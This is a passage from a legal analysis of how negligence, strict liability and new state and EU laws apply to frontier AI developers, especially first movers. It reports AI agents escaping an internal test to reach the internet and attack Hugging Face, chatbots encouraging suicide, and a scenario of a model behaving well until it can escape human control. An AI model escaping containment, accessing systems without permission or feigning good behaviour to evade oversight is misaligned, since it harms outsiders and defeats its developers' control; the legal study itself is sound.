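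This rule can greatly raise a first mover's burden. A company that has tested a new model may be the only one that knows what it can do. In OpenAI's case, an internal team had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, and a jury could consider that when judging the decision to continue the test in June. A follower with the same test results would face the same standard, and so would a startup founded by engineers who had seen them.

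### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges off New Jersey when a storm sank two of the barges. A working radio receiver would have picked up a storm warning in time for the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had one. The tugs' owner pointed out that most tug companies did not provide radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the owner, because a suitable radio was cheap and a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel 2016) quotes Hand's view that custom is "never" the measure of negligence.

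Industry custom still matters as evidence. If a company takes less care than its competitors, the jury has a strong reason to find it negligent. Matching them counts in the company's favor but is not a complete defense, because a court could find every company in the industry careless, for example if none of them read their AI agents' logs.

A first mover's liability depends heavily on which safeguards count as "available". Hand faulted the owner for not providing radios, which already existed. A company that reaches a capability first isn't negligent for lacking a safeguard that nobody could yet build, but it can be negligent for ignoring a cheap one from another field, such as the monitoring that banks and cybersecurity firms already use. Pointing out that no other AI company had adopted it would be a weak defense.

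### Promises and published policies

Under the doctrine of voluntary undertaking, someone who starts helping another person without having a duty to must use reasonable care. The injured person must usually show that the careless help increased the danger or that someone relied on it. Suppose an AI company offers to watch a hospital's network for attacks by the company's own agents, and the hospital cancels its own monitoring. If the company then watches carelessly, it may be liable for an attack it missed.

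Most victims of an AI accident will never have read a developer's public promises, so they can't easily show that they relied on them. But several developers have also promised governments that they will guard against dangerous behavior by their models, and Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that governments have regulated less in return. He argues that courts should therefore not let these companies deny that they owe the public such care. He admits that this stretches existing doctrine, but notes that product liability similarly grew from a seller's implied promise to the buyer into a duty to the public at large.

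A company's own safety policy can also count against it. If the policy requires staff to stop a test after a certain alert and they continue, someone injured by the test can use the policy to show that the company recognized the danger and considered stopping practical. Judges generally don't treat such a policy as the legal standard, partly because a company with strict rules would then be worse off than one with none. But the policy may carry unusual weight against a first mover, since there may be little other evidence of what careful people do.

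### Does reliance on custom punish innovators?

If courts judge conduct by custom, anyone who departs from custom takes a legal risk, even when the new method is better. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that this approach taxes innovators and subsidizes those who copy conventional technology.

Parchomovsky and Stein give the example of a physician named Jane, who invents a new way to stabilize the heads of people with back injuries. It permanently damages the spines of 2% of patients, while the customary treatment damages 5% and costs the same. Among 1,000 patients, Jane's method injures 20 people instead of 50. The 30 people it spares will never know who they are, but the 20 it injures can sue and cite her departure from normal practice. Doctors who injure 50 patients in the customary way may win every case. Parchomovsky and Stein expect people like Jane to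 give up on some inventions, leave others unsold and concentrate on small improvements to familiar methods. They propose that courts either ignore custom and compare costs and benefits, or give worthwhile innovations the same protection as custom.

Some evidence suggests that doctors follow custom to avoid liability. In a 2015 review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, the law professor Mark Geistfeld describes research by Michael Frakes and colleagues. When states switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national standards, local surgery rates moved toward the national rate. This shows that the legal standard changes how doctors behave, but not how many inventions the old standard prevented.

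Medicine is also the field where the argument is strongest, because custom there is usually the standard of care. Elsewhere courts follow *The T.J. Hooper*, which Henderson considers good for innovators because companies would have a reason never to change anything if following custom were a complete defense. He also doubts that courts should exclude evidence of custom, because an innovator like Jane needs it to prove that her method is safer than the usual one. Geistfeld adds that a custom applies only to the circumstances it developed for, so a defendant whose situation is significantly different can argue that there is no relevant custom.

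A company that is first to build an AI capability can often make that argument. Parchomovsky and Stein's worry applies better to a company that replaces an established safeguard with a new kind, even if that company is the last to build the capability. For instance, a company that uses an automated monitor where its rivals use human reviewers will have to explain to a jury why it dropped the reviewers, even if the monitor catches more attacks.

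### How a first mover's findings affect followers

Suppose the first mover in the containment example runs the $1 million test, finds that the containment averts $500 million of expected harm, and publishes the result. Followers working on similar systems can no longer rely on the $10 million estimate as a defense. They know the danger, or should know it, because a reasonable company reads important safety research in its own field.

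Publication can also make the precaution cheaper. If $40 million of the $50 million was spent on design work that followers can now copy, they pay only $10 million. They would then have to adopt the containment if it lowered their risk by more than 0.001 percentage points, instead of 0.005. A follower could therefore be negligent for omitting a safeguard that the first mover could reasonably have omitted. The discovery also raises the standard for everything the first mover does afterward.

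Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures might go further and impose extra damages or penalties on a developer that carelessly causes a catastrophe it could plausibly have avoided by using a safeguard that at least one comparable developer already used. The developer's directors could also be personally liable. This would make the most careful company's practice close to a minimum for the rest.

None of this happens if the first mover keeps its findings secret. Publishing gives it one commercial advantage, since its rivals must now pay for the same precautions, but anyone who sues the first mover will read the findings too.

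### The case for negligence

Most scholars who write about liability for AI have wanted to replace negligence with something stricter. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, mainly because it is general. Product liability applies chiefly to things that companies sell, so it may not cover a model that escapes during internal testing, as OpenAI's prototype did. Negligence covers such an escape, as well as careless security that lets someone steal a model and careless publication of a model's weights. It also lets judges consider the benefits of AI to people other than the developer and its customers. He thinks strict liability would tend to suppress those benefits.

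He admits that the law's weaker protection against purely financial losses leaves a serious gap. Suppose a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, but the company spends heavily on investigating what happened and protecting itself. Existing tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, gives the company no remedy. Hugging Face was in much the same situation.

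To fill the gap, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts require developers to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. In the database example, a court could borrow from the federal law against computer hacking. He finds some support in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let victims of a banker's fraud sue the bank for failing to supervise him when it knew, or should have known, that he might cheat someone. He argues that a developer has an even closer connection to its agent because it made the agent.

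### The malfunction rule

Injured people also have trouble proving carelessness inside a company whose technology few outsiders understand. Many of the experts who could explain it to a jury used to work for the large AI companies or depend on them for access to their models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule. If a chatbot urged a user to kill himself, a jury could find the developer negligent on that evidence alone. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

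The proposal extends an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows when people are careful.

This would take away much of the advantage a first mover gets from having no custom to violate. But the inference depends on experience of the kind people have with falling barrels, and nobody knows yet how often a careful developer's model will misbehave in an entirely new way. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could identify a malfunction by asking whether the behavior would be seriously unlawful for a human, or whether it violates clear expectations of safety. Those tests work well for recognizing bad behavior but are less reliable for showing that the developer was careless, especially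 the first time the behavior occurs. The milder version of the rule works better here because it leaves the jury free to decide that the developer did everything it reasonably could.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

The Hand formula can require a company to investigate a danger, but the results may be used against it. When a developer tests for a new risk, it creates documents that can help an injured person prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew it might. That knowledge can also expose the company to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He considers this especially worrying in AI because society depends on the developers themselves to discover the dangers, and there is little regulation to counter that discouragement.

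A company can be liable for failing to investigate. But the injured person would have to show that a proper test would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have acted differently, which is hard to prove when the test never took place. A first mover that doesn't investigate has the best chance of escaping liability, since no other company has investigated either.

Negligence also works poorly when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. In Ramakrishnan's example of the three safety programs, the developer is worth $5 billion, so it can't lose more than that however much damage it does. He argues that negligence still gives it a significant incentive to adopt the better programs, because a careful company may escape liability. But on his own figures, a company that cared only about money would choose the basic program over the comprehensive one. The basic program costs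 $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, for a total expected cost of $60 million. The comprehensive program costs $200 million even if it guarantees that the company never pays damages.

Ramakrishnan accepts that liability alone can't deal with losses this large or with the incentive to remain ignorant. He suggests extra damages for companies that fail to look for harms and report them, or that fail to hire independent investigators. He doubts that these would be enough. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks before anyone gets hurt, with government or independent experts supervising.

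### The chatbot lawsuits

The main negligence cases against AI developers so far concern what chatbots said to vulnerable people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her teenage son killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. The ruling suggests that such claims can get past the first stage, but it didn't establish that anyone had been careless, because a judge at that stage assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they could support a claim. The companies agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases in January 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes, so no jury decided what care they owed.

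In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the family of a teenager who killed himself alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to do so. The family also alleges that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o to beat Google's Gemini by a day, compressing months of planned safety testing into a week. It alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health.

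If the family proves its account, the race to be first could help it win. Under the Hand formula, the burden of the precaution was a delay, and the developer's main loss from it would have been the chance to launch before a competitor. A jury might give that loss little weight against the risk to users. No verdict in *Raine* is known, and in November 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the developer would be held liable.

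In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the families, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One concerns a 15-year-old who killed himself, and the other two concern adults who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The group expects the three suits to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, in separate but coordinated actions.

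Foreseeability is central to a Florida case in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The argument that OpenAI could not have known may weaken with each similar case, because every complaint gives developers further notice of how people use their chatbots.

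The escape of OpenAI's agents in July has also led to a lawsuit, though not for negligence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the fund and three other advocacy groups filed in November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. It cites the July attack and later incidents involving several companies' models. The groups seek a court order against the companies, not damages.

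## Strict liability for new and uncommon dangers

Under strict liability, if a construction crew's dynamite throws a rock through your roof, the crew has to pay for the damage no matter how careful it was. American courts reserve this rule mainly for a short list of dangerous and unusual activities. The first company to do something dangerous is at least doing something unusual. Several legal scholars want courts to add frontier AI to the list.

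### From a flooded mine to six factors

In 1860 a Lancashire mill owner named John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site but didn't realize these led to a neighbor's coal mine. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded the mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, since he had left the work to people who seemed competent. The House of Lords made him pay anyway in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). A lower-court judge had held that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns, in the House of Lords, limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

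Some American courts refused to follow. When a steam boiler exploded and landed on a neighbor's property, New York's highest court required proof of negligence, reasoning in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873) that "we must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads". Most states later accepted some version of the English rule. The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, extended it to "ultrahazardous" activities in general in 1938. Section 520 of the second Restatement, from 1977, calls them "abnormally dangerous" and gives courts six factors to weigh. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, uses these factors as her starting point for AI:

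1. how high the risk of some harm to people, land or belongings is
2. how likely the harm is to be great
3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
4. how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
5. how unsuitable the place is for it
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Section 20 of the third Restatement, published in 2010, imposes strict liability for an activity only if it meets two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

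### Common usage

The 1977 Restatement's commentary treats driving as common usage, although cars kill many people, and blasting as uncommon because few people do it, although builders regularly need it. One justification for the distinction is that drivers expose one another to roughly equal risks, so each driver gains something from the others' freedom from strict liability, while someone who does no blasting gains nothing comparable from the freedom of a company blasting next door.

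A first mover is almost always doing something uncommon, but so is the second company and probably the tenth. The factor therefore puts a heavier burden on early developers as a group, but gives no reason to treat the first more strictly than the second. It can also stop applying to all of them at once if the activity becomes common.

Weil thinks that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not common usage, because it takes so much computing power. Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as more companies become able to build models with dangerous abilities. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that within a year and a half, openly available Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model.

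The two sides may be describing different activities. Only a few companies might ever train frontier models, just as only a few companies do blasting, which remains subject to strict liability after more than a century. But running a powerful model could become as ordinary as driving. An example in the third Restatement's commentary also weakens Weil's position. Even when a single utility supplies a whole town with electricity, the commentary treats this as common usage because the wires reach nearly every home. A court could reason the same way about a chatbot that most households use, even if only one company could have built it.

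### Airplanes and the people underneath them

Aviation is the best-known case of strict liability receding as a technology spread. A balloonist named Guille landed in a New York vegetable garden, and a crowd rushed in after him and trampled the plants. The balloon itself did about $15 of damage, but in *Guille v. Swan* (1822) the court made him pay $90, which included the damage done by the crowd, because he could not control where he landed and should have expected people to come running.

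In 1922, the commissioners who draft model state laws proposed making aircraft owners absolutely liable for damage on the ground, and many states adopted the rule. The 1938 Restatement called aviation ultrahazardous "in its present stage of development" because even a well-built and well-flown plane might crash. But the commissioners withdrew their model law in 1943, and in *Boyd v. White* (1954) a California appeals court required proof of negligence. Section 520A of the 1977 Restatement kept strict liability for ground damage, partly because people on the ground can't protect themselves from a falling plane. Most courts that later considered the question rejected strict liability. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a plane had run out of fuel and hit a couple's property in Seattle. A divided Washington Supreme Court required proof of negligence, reasoning that flying was a matter of common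 usage and that its value outweighed its dangers. A handful of states, including New Jersey and Vermont, still had strict liability statutes at the time.

Flying became both common and much safer over those decades, so we can't tell from this history which change mattered more. The stricter rule covered everyone who flew early, so the tenth airline of 1925 faced the same liability as the first. The history also shows that the rule can last for decades after the pioneering stage ends.

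The law has so far treated AI differently. Scholars were proposing strict liability for AI by 2016, years before chatbots reached a mass market, but Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

### Whether to go ahead at all

The main economic argument for strict liability is that it makes people weigh the risks of decisions that courts tend not to examine in negligence cases. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who hits someone. The court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large SUV or whether the trip was worth the risk. A strictly liable driver would have to consider those questions himself, because he would pay for every accident he caused.

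A company that is first to release a capability also chooses whether and when to release it. Suppose waiting six months would let a company reduce the expected harm from a release by $300 million but cost it $200 million in profit. If the company expects to pay for all the harm, it will wait. Under negligence, it may release at once if it expects a jury to consider only whether it ran the usual tests.

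Ramakrishnan's view that a release can itself be careless applies here too. He argues that courts don't question a driver's choice of route because social norms permit driving for pleasure, but that no such norm permits a company to release a system it knows may behave dangerously. Even so, a jury might not penalize a company for releasing a model six months too early if the model had passed its tests.

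### The six factors and frontier models

Henson applies the factors to an algorithm that favored White patients over Black patients when hospitals used it to choose who received extra care. She concludes that it arguably qualifies as abnormally dangerous. A frontier model raises different questions, whose answers depend on whether the company is training it, using it internally or releasing it.

**Degree of risk.** During training, the risk to outsiders depends mainly on how well the machines are isolated. Internal use is riskier when agents have tools and some route to the internet, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Release exposes the most people to risk. Data theft fits this factor poorly, but Porcaro thinks courts might extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm.

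The size of the possible harm is the factor that most favors strict liability. Under the Restatement's commentary, a small probability of harm can be enough if the harm would be very large. Weil argues that if courts are convinced that advanced AI poses a significant risk of human extinction, they should treat both training and deploying it as abnormally dangerous. The argument is much weaker for a routine chatbot update.

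Weil and Porcaro both argue that nobody can make AI systems reliably safe. Developers don't fully understand what they build, and people keep finding ways around the guardrails. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Axios report that leading AI executives and researchers believe a major incident is inevitable.

However, evidence of carelessness can weaken a claim on this factor. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable because ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. OpenAI could make the same argument about the July attack. If stopping the test after the June alert would have prevented the attack, then care could have eliminated the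 danger. This defense would be awkward because it comes close to admitting negligence.

**Common usage.** Training frontier models is still rare, as is testing a model's hacking abilities with its safeguards off. Release is harder to classify because only a few companies develop these models, but millions of people use them once they are released.

**Place.** This factor made sense for reservoirs and explosives, which are safer in a desert than in a city. Henson would drop it for AI, along with the common usage factor. But place could still matter in choosing where to test AI. A company that tests a hacking agent on a network with a path to the internet has chosen a worse place than one that tests it on machines with no outside connection.

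Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability concerns AI's value to the community. He expects AI to bring large benefits to people who never pay its developers. A model might diagnose rare diseases or help defenders repair software. The two-part test in the third Restatement omits this factor, so a court using that test would have less room to consider his argument.

Ramakrishnan has a further doctrinal objection to treating release this way. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what their customers do. They reason that the danger of a gun, for example, comes from its misuse and not from the sale. A developer that lets the public use its model resembles the seller. But when its own agents escape during a test, the harm doesn't depend on anything a customer did, so the developer looks more like the defendant in Rylands.

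The doctrine therefore fits dangerous internal testing better than release, at least when the harm is physical. Weil admits that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation", although he thinks it would serve the doctrine's purpose.

### Dangers nobody could have discovered

Negligence law leaves people to bear wholly unknown dangers, and strict liability often does too. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court denied the farmer strict liability because blasting is abnormally dangerous due to flying rocks and vibration, not the risk of frightening mink. English law has a similar limit. In *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery's solvent had seeped into a public water supply. The House of Lords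 ruled for the tannery because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills occurred.

In 2024 the European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985 and explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can then escape liability through the "development-risk defense", by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

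The defense is narrower than it sounds. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company or its industry knew. But that knowledge must have been accessible. The court's Advocate General had given the example of a study published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could hardly have known about.

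A first mover benefits most from this defense, since a defect is hardest to discover before anyone has used such a product. Once the first mover or an outside researcher publishes the danger, the defense weakens for every company that later markets a similar product. If the first mover hides what it found, followers may be able to argue that the knowledge was inaccessible to them, but the first mover's own records would show that the defect was discoverable.

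Under the 1985 rules, the defense depended on what anyone could have discovered when the product went on sale. The new directive also counts knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product. A developer that runs its model as an online service can therefore lose the defense after launch. A developer that publishes its model's weights and gives up control of them may keep the defense for longer, even though it can't recall the model.

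Member states can make exceptions to the defense. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg removed it entirely, Spain removed it for food and medicines, and France removed it for products made from the human body. The new directive lets countries keep such rules. They may add new exceptions only for particular categories of products, and only if the public interest justifies the exceptions and they go no further than necessary. A country could conceivably add an exception for advanced AI, and the company would then have to pay for harm that nobody could have predicted.

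EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Its rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while earlier products stay under the 1985 regime. Private parties generally can't sue each other under an EU directive until a country has put it into national law, so people in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait. Only individuals can claim under the new rules, which probably don't cover a prototype that never left the laboratory.

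### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A legislature can impose strict liability without waiting for courts to extend the old factors to AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a bill for American states to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity.

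The bill applies to a developer that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that builds, maintains or controls a frontier model. The model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and to cause a catastrophe. The 10²⁶ figure is in brackets, so each state can choose its own. The bill exempts cloud providers, universities, ordinary users, and companies that only use or resell a model. Porcaro's version, by contrast, might make the hosting provider and the user liable together.

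Any of four outcomes counts as catastrophic harm: at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths and injuries can come from one event or accumulate over twelve months across all of a developer's models. Property damage can also accumulate over twelve months.

Under strict liability, it is no defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, or that the developer took every reasonable precaution.

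When several developers are responsible for a harm, liability is joint and several, so a victim can collect the full amount from any of them. That developer can then seek contributions from the others in proportion to their part in causing the harm. Suppose one company builds a model, another retrains it for laboratory work, and the retrained model helps someone cause $2 billion of damage. If the second company has no money, the first may have to pay it all. A developer can also be responsible for harm from a model that another developer trained on its model's outputs, a practice called distillation.

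Under the act, victims can sue individually or as a class within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. State attorneys general can seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm involves critical infrastructure. Developers can't use contracts to force customers into arbitration or make them pay damages the developer owes. The act leaves existing negligence and product liability claims in place.

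The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that requiring proof of negligence is unfair when a few laboratories hold the evidence. This reason is especially strong for a first mover, because no other company can tell a court what the first mover's engineers should have done. But the bill does not distinguish between first movers and followers. Its threshold is an amount of computing, so unlike the old common-law test, it would continue to cover frontier developers after their work became common. A follower that reached the same capability with less computing might not be covered at all.

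The bill leaves some gaps. An accident that killed 99 people would stay under ordinary law unless it met one of the other tests, and the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly not meet any of them. The clause that declares frontier AI abnormally dangerous lists development, training and release, but not internal use. The next clause covers all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model, so a court would probably include an escape from an internal test, though the wording leaves room for dispute. Several clauses refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term the definitions don't include.

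### Benefits that go to other people

In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge reasoned that the owner of a dangerous machine should stop using it if its profits could not cover the damage it caused. Weil similarly argues that if the benefits of a new AI model exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at nearly the same pace. Liability will slow them down only when expected damages approach the benefits, which is when he wants them to slow down.

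Ramakrishnan answers that under strict liability a developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a model tells people which doses of a common medicine are safe. If the company must pay whenever someone uses the answer to hurt himself, it has a reason to make the model refuse, even when the answer would help far more people than it would harm. He thinks that, for similar reasons, liability has led vaccine makers to leave the market or produce too little.

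Weil proposes subsidizing the beneficial kinds of AI separately. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work. A general subsidy might keep the company in business, but it would still lose money on each risky answer. To fix that, the government would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which would take more expertise than it is likely to have.

The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids much of this problem by covering only catastrophes. A developer would have little reason to withhold advice about medicine doses, though deaths across all its models add up over a year. The developer would still have a strong reason to limit help with biology or hacking, where useful and dangerous requests look alike.

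A model by the economist Joshua Gans, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), suggests that the best level of liability depends on how many companies sell AI that can help both cyberattackers and defenders. Liability raises the price of AI for attackers, defenders and ordinary users. Attackers and defenders then both spend less, which saves resources, and attacks succeed as often as before. But some ordinary users can no longer afford the service, and compensation gives targets less reason to defend themselves. When a single company sells the AI and access to cybersecurity tools is fixed, partial liability may be justified in the model, but full liability never is if the service is worth providing. More competition can lower the best level further. On this view, a first mover that is briefly the only seller might reasonably face more liability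 than companies in the crowded market that follows, but still less than the bill would impose.

### Open-weight models

For five years after release, the bill makes a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions of the model. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for harm caused through other companies' products does have some reason to make those products itself.

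Ramakrishnan argues that publishing a model with hacking abilities may sometimes do more good than harm, particularly once many attackers have such models. Defenders can use it to find flaws in their own systems, and independent researchers can study how it works. A court deciding a negligence claim can consider both these benefits and the marginal risk. If four equally capable models are already free to download, publishing a fifth adds little danger, and a jury might find the decision reasonable.

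Strict liability would treat the first and fifth releases alike. If an attacker happened to use the fifth model, its developer would be liable, even if the attacker could easily have used one of the other four. For open weights, a negligence rule is therefore better suited to imposing a stricter duty on the first mover than on its followers.

Neither rule covers everything an open release may lead to. Weil notes that when a company publishes an advanced model, its rivals can learn from it, catch up and rush out careless products. If one of those products hurts someone, the victim couldn't plausibly sue the company that published the first model.

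### Damage larger than the company

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other, and the more dangerous way is more profitable. Suppose the company is worth $800 billion. Because it can't lose more than that, its expected loss under strict liability is 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion, either way, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer one.

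Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had been careful. If that gave the company an even chance of avoiding liability, its expected loss would fall by half, to $4 billion. It could then give up as much as $4 billion in profit for safety and still be better off. Strict liability gives the company a reason to make the disaster less likely, since halving the probability also saves $4 billion, but it doesn't reward precautions that only make the disaster smaller.

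Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe it could never pay for. He wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk it took as well as for the harm. Suppose a company can pay at most $10 billion per case, and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. Punitive damages could then total up to $10 trillion for every catastrophe. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion.

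Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages for near misses, with part of the money going into a fund for AI safety, and compulsory insurance. This use of punitive damages depends on smaller accidents happening first. A first mover has the least reason to expect them, because no one has yet seen how its kind of system fails. Weil also warns that a capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, leaving no near miss to punish.

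Strict liability could also leave the public knowing less about what went wrong. Ramakrishnan observes that a person suing for negligence has to investigate the company's tests, internal arguments and shortcuts, and that such investigations have exposed dangerous products. Under strict liability, the person suing has less reason to investigate because they don't have to prove carelessness. After a first accident, the records an investigation would uncover may be what other developers most need to see.

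### How much agreement a court needs

Critics of strict liability also argue that courts have applied it to dangers that nobody disputes, such as those of dynamite and tigers. Experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and a judge has no obvious way to settle the question.

The early history of the doctrine partly supports them. In 1864, while Fletcher's claim was before the courts, a new dam above Sheffield failed and killed about 240 people. The judges in Fletcher's case, which also involved a burst reservoir, did not need experts to tell them that reservoirs were dangerous. Ramakrishnan adds that even if everyone agreed about the worst cases, it would be hard to decide which other AI systems were abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated software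 does, or one that finds them in simple software. He thinks a court could decide only by weighing risks against benefits, as negligence law already does.

Some of the disagreement has narrowed. In 2023, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems. But neither shows how large the danger is.

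If courts wait until experts agree about a danger, they will usually impose strict liability only after the first serious accidents. The first mover would then face a more lenient rule than its followers, even though it acted when the activity was least understood. Legislatures can avoid this by acting earlier, as states did when they made aircraft owners liable in the 1920s, but the danger may turn out to be smaller than they feared.

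## Laws that place duties on frontier developers

Legislatures that want to act before the first accident need a test that regulators can apply in advance. Lawmakers therefore look for measurable signs that a company is near the frontier, such as how much computing power it uses or how much money it earns. Whether a company was first to reach a capability would be a poor test, because companies often build models in secret.

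### How the laws define the frontier

The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations performed during training. For the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each word or piece of a word the model reads. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion such pieces therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations (6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³).

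California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to. Later reinforcement learning counts toward the total. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reserves most duties for "large" developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

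New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act first used a different test. The version that passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Under a rule aimed at followers, a model trained on a frontier model's outputs could also count as a frontier model if it had similar abilities and its computing cost exceeded the $5 million threshold described in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's two thresholds and omits the rule aimed at followers.

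The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely across the EU because of what the most capable models can do. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable, so the EU, unlike California and New York, can cover a pioneer that needed little computing.

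### What developers have to do

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies had previously published such frameworks voluntarily. The framework must describe how the company tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and manages internal use of its models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without human supervision, or escaping control.

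The company largely decides what its own framework requires. A cautious first mover that promises to stop testing after a certain alert can therefore break the law by continuing, even where a rival that promised less would not. The company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. But it must also explain in the framework how it takes account of "industry-consensus best practices", so when a safeguard spreads from one company to others, followers have to address it.

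SB 53 requires all developers above the computing threshold, large or small, to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. However, its fines apply only to large developers. A startup with little revenue that reached a dangerous capability first would have to report a critical safety incident but would face no fine under the act for failing to do so.

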